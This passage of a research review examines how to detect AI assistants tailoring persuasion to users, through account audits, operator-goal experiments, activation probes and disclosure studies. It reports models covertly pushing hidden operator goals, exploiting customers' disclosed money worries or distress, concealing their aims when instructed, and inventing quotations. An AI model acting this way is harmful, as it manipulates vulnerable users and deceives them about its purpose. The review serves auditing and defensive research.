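- An answer with memory and an answer without it differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did (P < 0.001). That is about 0.1 points on the judges' scale.
- Turning memory on moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party (P < 0.05).
- ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

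Both recommendations came with memory on, but two cases are too few to show that memory caused them. If memory made no difference, both would still come with memory on a quarter of the time.

The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise, since the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone. The change in slant was largest for questions about news. Answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to the researchers' post, as quoted in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026).

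The researchers call the analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. They give two examples. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the rating went from 0 to −3, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate. Both shifts are atypical, at about 15 and 30 times the average effect.

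#### Why each question needed four answers

Collecting two answers in each setting let the researchers measure how much ChatGPT's answers vary by chance and subtract that variation, as in a persona audit. With only one, they could not have told chance differences from an effect of memory.

The 0.12 figure does not reflect the direction of changes, so it could also rise if memory made ChatGPT's answers more erratic. The shift toward the user's own party is better evidence that ChatGPT responded to people's politics, because erratic changes would be as likely to go one way as the other. However, that shift is the less certain of the two results, with a P value known only to be below 0.05.

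### Accommodation, and how far it could add up

The answers shifted toward each user's own party, which is accommodation. Someone using memory to win votes for one party would have tried to push Democrats and Republicans in the same direction.

The audit would have caught a push toward one party, but the judges scored only which side each answer favoured, so they could have missed a change in the arguments. Comparing answers with memory on and off would also miss any slant present in both settings, such as one caused by a hidden instruction. The researchers have the text of the answers, so they could look for tailored arguments by scoring which reasons and facts each answer contains.

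A shift of 0.1 points is very small, and chance variation would usually hide it in a single answer. Averaging many answers reduces the chance variation without reducing the shift. The average of *n* independent answers varies by chance by 1/√*n* standard deviations, which for 100 answers is 0.10, the same size as the shift. Someone who asked ChatGPT about politics every day for a few months would therefore get a slightly friendlier picture of their own side, and fairly consistently.

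Repetition alone, however, does not increase the lean. A hundred answers that each lean by 0.10 standard deviations still lean by 0.10 on average. The lean might grow if political conversations gave ChatGPT more evidence of the user's views, but a four-day audit cannot show whether this happens.

The researchers also didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinion. Kalla's chatbot covertly argued for one side for eight weeks and had little effect, and ChatGPT's lean is much subtler. Like other accommodation, it is more likely to make people surer of their views than to change their votes. Across the electorate, the effects on the two parties would also partly cancel out. Depending on the survey question, 8% to 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, so even a slight hardening of views could affect many people.

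A user working alone could not reliably detect a lean this small. They would need about 1,570 answers in each setting, according to the formula used for persona audits, or somewhat fewer if they kept repeating one question. If someone turns memory off, asks again and gets a different answer, the difference is probably due to chance.

### Privacy and who takes part

Account audits expose private information about volunteers and people they know. Some participants in the field study of 800 users also shared their saved memories, which included health histories, illegal drug use and details about friends and children who had not agreed to take part. The researchers kept these memories private. They also withheld most of the full answers because ChatGPT and Gemini often cited personal details to justify recommendations, so other researchers cannot check those answers for missing facts or a change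 of argument.

In the Princeton audit, participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part, and software removed further sensitive details. These redactions protect participants and help keep the judges blind, but they may also remove some of the best evidence of tailoring.

Consent is harder to obtain when people don't know what their account contains. *Personalization Double Binds* reports that 68% of the ChatGPT users did not know that saved memories existed, including 55% of those who had some. After looking at their memories, 91% said they would keep using the feature, but by the end of the study, after seeing personalised answers to the researchers' questions, only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on. Taking part can therefore change how people use their accounts, which complicates repeat audits of the same people.

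The volunteers may also be unusual. The 800 users came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and Entezami and Endres recruited at one university. People willing to let a browser extension operate their ChatGPT account are probably less worried about privacy than most and may have told ChatGPT more about themselves, which would make their average lean larger than other users'. Long surveys make the problem worse because people drop out. The field study stopped at 13 prompts to limit dropout, but an extension can send more because participants don't have to copy anything.

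Scripted tests are better for following changes over time. The LLM Election Observatory, an MIT project described in *Q&A* (Abazorius, 2026), put a fixed set of election questions to several chatbots every few days before the midterms, using simulated users who differed in location, party and other traits. Researchers could run a test like this continuously and use occasional account audits to check whether answers to real users differ in similar ways.

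### What remains when memory is off

Even with memory switched off, the model can often still access the user's full name, approximate location and data about how they use the account, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project. Asking ChatGPT what it can access is not a reliable way to find out. In the field study, it told 39% of the people who had entered their name in its settings that it did not know their name.

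Even with memory off, users also reveal something about themselves through what they write and how they write it, as when a haulier types a hurried question about diesel. In the Princeton audit, the extension sent questions the researchers had written, so ChatGPT got no such cues from participants' writing style. The 0.10 figure therefore measures what memory adds, and the total effect of who is asking could be larger.

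The researchers could estimate some of the rest by comparing the answers that Democrats and Republicans in the same state got to the same question with memory off. Any difference beyond chance would have to come from names, locations or other account data. To include the effect of writing style, they could have participants ask in their own words, but people who word a question differently may also be asking for different things.

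## Detecting tailoring from a conversation or from inside the model

Persona audits and account audits compare several answers to the same question, but a single conversation has no other answer to compare against. The student's transcript would read the same if the assistant gave everyone, including the haulier, the fairness argument for a carbon tax. A consumer-protection agency with many complaints has the same problem, because each comes from a different person who asked a different question.

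Some tailoring leaves evidence in a single transcript. If a user mentions a worry and the assistant then presents it as a reason to buy something, the transcript contains both statements.

### Customers who mention a weakness

The fullest attempt to detect tailoring from transcripts is *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers 15 models, 540 everyday decisions and 619,600 replies. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks the company's assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. When the operator gave it no goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher, citing "how tight things are right now".

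The experiment had four steps:

1. Find the model's own preference. The researchers asked each model 20 times which of two options the customer should take, and kept the decision only if the model clearly favoured one.
2. Make the other option the operator's goal, in a system prompt that the customer cannot see. If the model then recommends that option more often, the instruction is the likely cause.
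3. Write pairs of customer messages that differ by one sentence. One customer writes "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and the other "Money is not an issue for me right now". Other pairs contrast anxious customers with calm ones, inexperienced with knowledgeable, and people who have nobody to ask with people who do.
4. Label the replies. Two LLM judges decided whether each reply pushed the customer toward the goal, and whether it exploited the disclosed situation by using it as a reason or as pressure. Sympathy did not count as exploitation, and neither did explaining the costs.

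A model might exploit money worries without any goal, or might mention every customer's finances once it has something to sell. To remove both effects, Jiang and colleagues calculated a difference-in-differences:

targeting = (*e*(goal, vulnerable) − *e*(no goal, vulnerable)) − (*e*(goal, control) − *e*(no goal, control))

Here *e* is the share of replies that exploit what the customer disclosed, and the control is a matched customer without the vulnerability. Suppose the goal raises *e* from 3% to 24% for customers who are short of money, and from 2% to 12% for matched customers who are not. The increases are 21 and 10 percentage points, so targeting, the difference between them, is 11 points.

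All but one of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal. The table gives the share of replies that pushed that goal for the nine models with openly available weights and for three commercial ones.

| Operator's instruction | Nine open models | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 13.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Goal, stated plainly | 54.1% | 88.0% | 31.3% | 2.1% |
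| Goal, described as approved company policy | 62.5% | 89.0% | 26.9% | 1.6% |
| Goal, with a score for success | 69.3% | 82.9% | 41.1% | 1.8% |
| Goal, with an order to hide it | 26.2% | 49.4% | 10.0% | 1.4% |

When the goal was stated plainly, the open models' targeting effect was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 points for financial strain. Twelve of the 15 models targeted at least one of these weaknesses. Whether customers had anyone to ask made no difference, and the models exploited customers who lacked knowledge slightly less than knowledgeable ones. Models usually offered anxious customers relief, and told customers who were short of money that the purchase was a saving or an investment.

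Telling the open models to hide their goal halved how much they pushed, but their targeting of financial strain barely changed, at 10.2 points. Gemini 3.6 Flash ended one seemingly balanced cost comparison by suggesting a payment plan for the $3,000 package it was supposed to sell.

Newer models were not consistently better or worse than older ones. GPT-6.1 Sol barely complied with any instruction, while Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest Gemini model in the study, had targeting effects of about 20 points for both distress and money. GPT-5.4 mini often pushed the goal it was given, but less with customers who were short of money than with those who were financially comfortable. It told one customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was instructed to sell.

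These customers disclosed their situation explicitly, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would exploit a weakness they had only inferred. It also concerns consumer advice, where a model often clearly rates one option as better. Jiang and colleagues always set the operator's goal against that rating, so they did not test a goal that agrees with it, as a carbon tax campaign's might.

### What a detector can find in a reply

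Jiang and colleagues then trained small language models to tell exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk. The training data consisted of a few thousand labelled replies, all from the open models with a plainly stated goal. The researchers tested these detectors on different decisions and on commercial models absent from the training data. Half of the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

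The better detector was 79% accurate when it had only the reply and 83% when it also had the customer's message. LLM judges without this training, including the commercial models GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged 62% at most. An auditor who simply asks a chatbot whether a transcript looks manipulative will therefore do little better than chance.

The customer's message matters because the same sentence can be exploitative in one conversation and harmless in another. The researchers kept the replies the same but swapped the customer's disclosure for its opposite, which often changed whether the reply counted as exploitative. On those pairs, a detector given only the reply could do no better than chance, while one given both the message and the reply was 96% accurate.

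Detectors did worse on weaknesses that were missing from their training. When trained on three of the four situations and tested on the fourth, they had an AUROC of 73%, meaning a 73% chance of scoring a randomly chosen exploitative reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector trained on the same number of replies from all four situations reached 84%, and random guessing would give 50%. A detector trained on money worries may therefore miss an appeal to loneliness, and would probably be even worse at finding an appeal to someone's politics.

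When the operator's goal was hidden, detectors could still recognise exploitation, with an AUROC of about 90%, but they could no longer reliably tell whether it came from the operator's instruction or from the model's own habits. On that task, AUROC fell from about 94% with a plainly stated goal to 61% for open models and 53% for commercial ones. Two human annotators did little better, with 56% and 66% accuracy on a sample of 50 replies. Adding examples of hidden goals to the detectors' training data raised AUROC for commercial models to 84%, so the replies did contain clues. But an operator can hide its goal in a way that no detector has been trained on.

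Neither detector would help much with the carbon tax example. The student and the haulier disclosed no weakness, and the assistant argued from the merits of the policy, which Jiang and colleagues deliberately count as legitimate persuasion. Covert advertising is also easier to define than this kind of tailoring. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) tests classifiers on replies where a model has inserted a short promotion for a named advertiser and left the rest unchanged. The argument about deregulation is the substance of the haulier's answer, not an insertion.

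### Why most flags could be wrong

The 79% accuracy comes from a test in which half the replies were exploitative. The share is probably much lower in real use, and then false alarms can outnumber correct flags.

Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 replies with a detector that flags 79% of exploitative replies and correctly passes 79% of the rest. If 2% of the replies are exploitative, the detector flags 158 of those 200, but also 2,058 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so only 7% of its 2,216 flags are correct. If 20% are exploitative, 1,580 of its 3,260 flags are correct, or 48%. Even then, an auditor who accused an operator based on one flag would be wrong more than half the time.

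The auditor can reduce false alarms by flagging only the highest-scoring replies. Jiang and colleagues tested detectors on a more realistic set of replies, 9.1% of which were exploitative pushes. The detectors caught 58% to 67% of the exploitative replies, and 53% to 65% of their flags were correct. These figures imply that the best detector wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the other replies. If only 2% of replies were exploitative and its error rates stayed the same, about 28% of its flags would be correct. The test conditions were also favourable, because the replies came from the models used in training.

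With a stricter threshold for flagging, the detectors would miss more exploitation, and they already missed the most serious cases most often. With open models, the detector that had both the message and the reply missed 29% of the exploitative pushes aimed at customers who were short of money, but only 10% of those aimed at customers who were not. Replies to people in difficulty often mention the difficulty sympathetically, which makes exploitation harder to detect. Jiang and colleagues therefore suggest a lower threshold, or human review, for replies to people who disclose distress or money worries.

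Flags are more useful for judging an operator than for judging a single reply. In the example, the detector would flag 21% of replies from an assistant that never exploited anyone and 32.6% from one that did so in 20% of its replies. An auditor could usually tell the two apart with about 100 replies. If the assistant exploited people in only 2% of its replies, the detector would flag 22.2%, and the auditor would need about 9,700 replies. The auditor would also need to know the false-alarm rate almost exactly, because an honest assistant with a false-alarm rate of 22% would look nearly the same as this one.

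A user who can keep talking to the assistant can also ask questions whose answers depend on who it thinks is asking. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) presents UMPeek, a method that uses an assistant's choices to infer what it has retained about a user, without access to its records. When one reply fits several explanations, UMPeek uses follow-up questions to separate them. The paper treats this as a privacy risk, but the haulier could use the same approach to find out whether his assistant thinks he is a conservative. He would still not know whether that affected its case for the tax.

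### Reading an attributed trait from the activations

Someone with access to the model itself can look for the trait inside it. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates a trait from one of these lists:

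*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *w*·*h* is the sum of the activations after each is multiplied by its weight. Suppose there were only two activations, 0.8 and −0.3, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The total would be 1.6 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.4, which gives an 80% probability that the user has the trait.

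Researchers find the weights by fitting the formula to conversations where they already know the user's trait. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) did this by adding an unfinished sentence about the user, such as one that stops just before naming the user's gender, and fitting a probe to the activations at that point. The study repeated the measurement after one, three and six more rounds of conversation to track how the model's representation of the user changed.

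In 2024, researchers built a chatbot with a dashboard that shows users which demographic traits the model has attributed to them. They used Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model, and located its internal representation of those traits. Users can change the traits on the dashboard, which also changes the representation inside the model. For example, a user could see and correct a wrong guess about their education. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) also shows people what a model infers about them from their chat history, but it doesn't use the model's activations, so its display cannot show which inferences affected an earlier answer.

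Later work has questioned what the probes measure. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) found that simple word counts from the conversation's text predicted users' demographics about as well as the dashboard's probes did. If someone writes about haulage, a probe can pick up the word "haulage" from the activations whether or not the model has inferred anything about the writer. Garg therefore proposes comparing a probe's accuracy with a floor, set by simple features of the text, and a ceiling, set by the best possible prediction from the whole text. If word counts were right 75% of the time, a probe 77%, and the best possible predictor 85%, the probe would have recovered only 2 of the 10 available points.

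An investigator also needs to know what the model infers about the user, which may be wrong. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a report from the research organisation Transluce, estimate this from the model's behaviour and call it the model's "revealed belief". For example, if a model answers a question about renewing a driving licence by naming an office in Tokyo, it is treating the user as a resident of Japan.

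Choi and colleagues trained a second model, called a decoder, to answer questions about the user from the first model's activations. On real conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder identified the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked Llama directly. It matched Llama's revealed belief about the user's gender 73% of the time. The decoder was better at predicting Llama's assumption than the user's actual gender, and the assumption matters more for detecting tailoring. The test on real conversations covered only gender because the researchers found no follow-up question about other traits that didn't bias the answer.

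*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe can fail badly outside the conditions it was built for. With Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on messages in which users stated their traits scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where the model has to infer the traits. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70. A developer who tested a probe only on users who announce their politics could wrongly conclude that it worked almost perfectly.

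### Changing the trait while the text stays the same

A probe can show that information about a trait is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. To test that, a researcher changes the attributed trait inside the model, leaves every word of the conversation alone, and checks whether the answer changes. For the carbon tax, the test would go like this:

1. Collect conversations in which the model treats the user as right-leaning and others in which it treats the user as left-leaning. Average the activations for each group at a chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction, *v*.
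2. Give the model the haulier's conversation, and replace the activations *h* at that layer with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the change.
3. Generate many answers and record which argument each one opens with.
4. Repeat with a random direction of the same length, since any disturbance can change an answer.

Suppose the market argument comes first in 60% of the haulier's ordinary answers, in 45% after a leftward shift in the model's estimate of his politics, and in 58% after a random change. The politics the model attributes to him would then account for about 13 points of the 15-point drop.

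Unlike a comparison of personas, this test can rule out relevance as the explanation. The text still mentions the haulier's firm, so the market argument is as relevant to him as before.

Holmov and colleagues built a method for reading and changing a model's representation of the user. After the model processes a conversation, they have it answer multiple-choice questions about, for example, the user's income or education. They then compress the model's activations into 128 numbers, and train the compression so that a copy of the model that was not given the conversation produces the same answers when it receives those numbers. Editing the numbers changes what the model attributes to the user.

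With Llama 3.1 8B, this changed the model's answers about the user to the intended trait 78% of the time. Adding a direction to the raw activations, a simpler method, worked 21% of the time, and a random direction 13%. Other traits also changed in 37% of cases. An auditor who changed the politics that the model attributed to a user might also change the attributed age or income, and would have to check which of these changes affected the answer.

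The 78% refers to questions about the user, not advice, but Holmov and colleagues also found effects on other answers, including different film recommendations. They found that changing the intent the model attributed to a user could change whether it refused an identically worded harmful request.

The closest test on politics is *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), which fitted probes to Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and found a direction that separates Republican from Democratic text with an AUROC of about 94%. Pushing the activations along this direction changed how the model completed political sentences. For a sentence about Medicare for All, a proposal for public health insurance, the model generated text praising the proposal's fairness after a push to the left and text calling it a nightmare for taxpayers after a push to the right.

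One result looked more like tailored persuasion. When asked what repealing Obamacare would do, the model opposed repeal whether it was pushed left or right, but its support for that position differed. After the push to the left, it quoted a Democratic politician, and after the push to the right, it warned of higher costs for people with existing illnesses and cited medical charities. Tam also found that the model made up quotations from real people to suit the side it was pushed toward.

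Tam interprets the direction as part of how the model represents its users, but the experiment does not establish that. The probes learned to identify which party had written a piece of text, so pushing along that direction may make the model write like a Republican without changing its representation of the user. A better test would take the direction from conversations with Republican and Democratic users and then measure the arguments in the model's replies. Removing the partisan direction also did not make the model reliably neutral, since its completion about Medicare for All still described the policy as a step back for patients.

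A negative result from such a test would not rule out tailoring either. The model may store the trait in more than one place, so that changing it at one layer has little effect. The assistant may also be responding to the topic of the conversation instead of the user's politics.

#### Descriptions of activations in plain language

Probes are also limited because someone must decide in advance which traits to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that avoids this. One model turns a list of activations into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction.

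Anthropic used the method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions indicated that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before the vodka came up. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

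This is a real case of a model acting on a guess about who the user was, and the developer traced it to its cause. It was easy to notice because the reply was in Russian, but nobody would notice a change in the order of two arguments without looking for it. The descriptions also contain many false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes and claims that recur across neighbouring pieces of text more, and confirm what they find by other methods.

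### What a developer can check

Outsiders can run all these tests on open models, and Anthropic has released versions of its method for some of those models. For ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, only the developer has the activations. The developer also has records that would often settle whether tailoring occurred, with much less effort.

| Record | Check | Evidence of tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' system prompts | Search for goals, orders to hide them, and orders to suit the argument to the user | Arguments that stop varying between users when the developer removes the instruction |
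| Memory notes and account details | Replay a real question with another user's notes | A different choice of arguments or facts |
| Conversation logs | Compare answers to similar questions across users to whom the model attributes different traits | Reasons or omissions that follow the trait |
| Training data and reward scores | Compare the scores of matched and mismatched arguments for each kind of user | Higher scores for the argument that fits the user's supposed politics |

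System prompts are the best place to start, because they can reveal the operator's goal directly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms require operators to register their commercial goals. An auditor could then look up whether an assistant had a goal instead of inferring it from replies written to conceal it. But an operator might not declare its real goal, and if it ran an open model on its own servers, the model's developer couldn't inspect its prompts.

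Logs contain enough conversations to reveal small differences, but the developer has to account for students and hauliers asking about different things. Statistical controls are one way to do this. According to The Decoder, Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the user's own values when it analysed the values expressed in more than 300,000 anonymised conversations. It found, for instance, that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was warmer and more deferential than Opus 4.7. A similar analysis could compare users instead of models. However, Anthropic used Sonnet 4.6 to label the values, and a model may miss habits it shares with the models being studied.

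Replaying conversations gives cleaner evidence than comparing logs, because the developer can keep the question the same and change only what the assistant has stored about the user. OpenAI did this in its test with different names. A developer could likewise vary a memory note about the haulier's firm and generate the thousands of answers needed to detect a slight shift.

Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about the user is less reliable. Holmov and colleagues cite research in which leading models changed their behaviour according to the user's inferred identity but rarely mentioned it.

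A developer that ran these checks would be investigating its own product, and perhaps its own paying customers. Outside auditors could make the results more credible without reading anyone's conversations. They could write the test in advance, including its questions and scoring, then have the developer run it on its records and return only the totals. They could also ask the developer to plant tailoring in some of the assistants without telling the staff who score the answers which assistants were changed.

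## Does telling users reduce the effect?

Since outsiders can seldom prove tailoring, an obvious remedy is to make companies tell users about it. But an assistant could tell the haulier who asks about the carbon tax at least four different things:

| What the assistant discloses | What the haulier would read |
|---|---|
| That it is an AI | "You are talking to a chatbot." |
| That it has a persuasive aim | "This chatbot has instructions to win your support for a carbon tax." |
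| That it tailors its arguments | "It chooses arguments to suit you." |
| Which traits it uses | "It assumes that you own a small firm and lean right." |

Telling users one of these four things can leave the other three hidden. The four disclosures also have quite different effects in experiments, so evidence about one is a poor guide to the others.

### That the speaker is an AI

Labelling a message as AI-written does not seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for four policies that few people have firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and showed the messages to 1,601 Americans. Some participants read that an expert AI had written the message, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved support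 by an average of 9.74 points. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so any real effect of the label must be small.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that telling people they were talking to an AI did not reduce persuasion in conversation either. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a GPT-5.6 chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. It moved people by 12.6 points when they saw no notice, and by 13.1 when a card before the chat and a banner throughout it identified the speaker as an AI. European law now requires chatbots to give this kind of notice.

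Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that people learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI. That can't be the whole explanation, because in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment only 31% of the people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message. People may judge a factual argument by its content. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) also found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that an AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories even when they thought it was human.

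### That it is trying to persuade

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group a card with the same AI label. The card also said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the policy, quoted the instructions, and revealed that the chatbot was not supposed to admit its aim. This group's opinions moved 6.3 points, about half as much as the other groups' did. They reported arguing back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier.

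The card combined several pieces of information, but a much vaguer warning may work about as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people before a political conversation that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the shift in opinion by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). Adding which side the model would take made no detectable difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI in general.

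A developer could show a warning like that to everyone without knowing what any operator was doing. But participants read it once, just before a single conversation, and people who see the same warning every day may stop noticing it. The absolute reductions were also modest, at 1.8 points in one experiment and a little over 3 in the other.

Announcing the aim reduced persuasion much less in an experiment on conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 among the 333 people in the standard version, and by 9.10 points among another 132 who were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The data were about six and a half times as likely if the announcement had no effect as if it had one (Bayes factor 6.52).

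That is moderate evidence, and the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the original effect. Plausible values range from 6.1 points less persuasion to 2.5 points more. That range just includes a halving of the effect, as in the political experiments, although Costello and colleagues put the probability that at least half the effect survived at 97% or higher.

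The topic may explain the difference. People who know a chatbot is trying to persuade them will look for weaknesses in its argument, and the case against a conspiracy theory usually has fewer weaknesses than the case for a housing policy. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief in conspiracy theories fell by only 3.8 points. Orchinik and Rand also expect that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs.

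However, a warning can make even a good factual argument less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. A message suggesting that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party reduced the correction's effect by 28%. Participants who saw this message wrote more and argued more, rather than disengaging.

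The wording of a warning may therefore matter as much as the topic. Costello and colleagues announced only an aim, while the warnings that worked also gave people a reason to distrust the speaker, such as one-sidedness, secrecy or partisan bias. A study could test this by varying only the wording and keeping the topic and model the same.

Warnings seem to affect shoppers less than voters. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time. When the chatbot was told to promote those books, 61.2% of people picked one. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% did.

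That drop of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant. Given the reported standard errors, the true drop could be as large as 12 or 13 points, or about 30% of the chatbot's effect above chance. The data are therefore consistent with the label moderately reducing the chatbot's effect, but not with the label halving it. Most people have less reason to resist a recommended novel than an argument against their politics.

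### That the message was tailored

Carrella and colleagues ran three studies, the fullest test so far of whether telling people about tailoring reduces its effect. Like Simchon and colleagues, they matched real political ads from Facebook to readers' openness to experience, using only participants in the top or bottom 30% for that trait. Each participant rated 15 ads for persuasiveness on a five-point scale: five that did not match their personality, five that did, and five that matched and came with a pop-up warning.

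In the first study, the pop-up also explained microtargeting and its dangers. In the second, the researchers moved that explanation to the instructions and checked that people had understood the task. They shortened the pop-up to a warning that the ad seemed to be in a style "tailored to appeal to you" and that this was probably microtargeting. The third study repeated the second with people who had never taken part in the team's research.

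| Study | Participants | Advantage of matched ads (points) | Lost with the pop-up (points) | Advantage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 | 88% |
| Second | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 | 78% |
| Third | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 | 63% |

Only the third reduction was statistically significant, and barely so (P = 0.046). Carrella and colleagues also tested whether the pop-up's effect was small enough to ignore, and concluded that it was in all three studies. But they counted anything under 0.126 points as negligible, when the whole advantage of matching was only 0.15 to 0.22 points. The third study's data are consistent with the pop-up removing as much as two-thirds of that advantage. The studies show that the pop-up didn't eliminate the advantage, but they don't rule out a useful reduction.

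The studies' design may also have made the warning look weaker than it would be elsewhere. Participants knew the personality data came from surveys they had filled in themselves, and most people mind that less than covert inference. They may have taken the warning as a recommendation, since it told them the ad suited them. They also rated ads instead of reporting their own opinions, so the studies can't show whether the warning made anyone harder to persuade.

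People can also notice tailoring without being told about it and still respond to it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI used participants' personal information to argue for a fixed ranking of stocks. Nobody told them, but they readily noticed, and the personalised argument still led them to revise judgements they had already reasoned through. The paper also cites an experiment in which a message matched to the reader's personality kept some of its effect even though readers knew about the matching and that an AI had written the message.

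In the large 2025 study of political conversations, though, personalisation added so little to chatbots' persuasiveness that a notice about tailoring would reduce persuasion by only about 5%, even if it cancelled the whole benefit. Revealing the persuasive aim cut persuasion by half in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. If the goal is to protect the haulier from being talked into the tax, he most needs to know that the assistant is trying to persuade him to support it.

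### Which traits it used

The evidence is thinnest on whether telling users what an assistant has inferred about them reduces the effect. *Sensed but Not Told*, the virtual-reality experiment with heart-rate and pupil data, comes closest to testing this. Halfway through, the researchers told the 24 participants which signals the chatbot could read. Before participants were told, the data raised the chatbot's rated persuasiveness by 1.42 points, compared with 0.33 afterward. The data's effect on participants' opinions did not change detectably.

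The disclosure always came before the third of four conversations, so tiredness or boredom could also explain the lower ratings. With so few participants, a real change in the chatbot's effect on opinions could easily have gone unnoticed. Participants learned which signals the chatbot received, but not how it had used them in any particular reply.

A disclosure can also fail because nobody reads it. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that inferred each user's interests, demographics and personality from their messages and worked suitable products into its answers. In one version, a small "Sponsored" link opened a pop-up that explained why the user was seeing the ad and could display the inferred profile. Each of the 179 participants used a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads.

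Even with the label, about half of the participants didn't notice any ads. Only three or four people clicked on the link, fewer than asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads, but the label made the chatbot seem less trustworthy and more intrusive. A company would therefore lose some of its users' trust by labelling its ads, and might gain some by hiding them.

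An assistant could put the same information in the conversation, where people look for it. It might tell the haulier that it had started with regulation because he seemed to run a small business, and offer the argument it gives other people. He could then correct the guess or compare the two arguments. Of the four disclosures, only this one tells him what to correct, so it would be useful to him even if he remained just as easy to persuade.

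### Pointing out tactics as they happen

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a more active form of disclosure. 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them toward something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. For about half of them, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then put a tag under each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users could click to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve.

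People with DISARM moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's goal, 78% less than the 15.3 points people moved without it. Among people with DISARM, intention to follow the chatbot's advice also fell, but by less than their opinion of its ethics. They challenged its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, and in about 40% they just carried on talking.

This is the largest reduction in any of these experiments, but DISARM relied on information that a real user's software would not have. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down its hidden goal and the tactic it was about to use, and the interface displayed that plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs at all. A developer might build something similar from a model's internal records, which a browser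 extension could not access.

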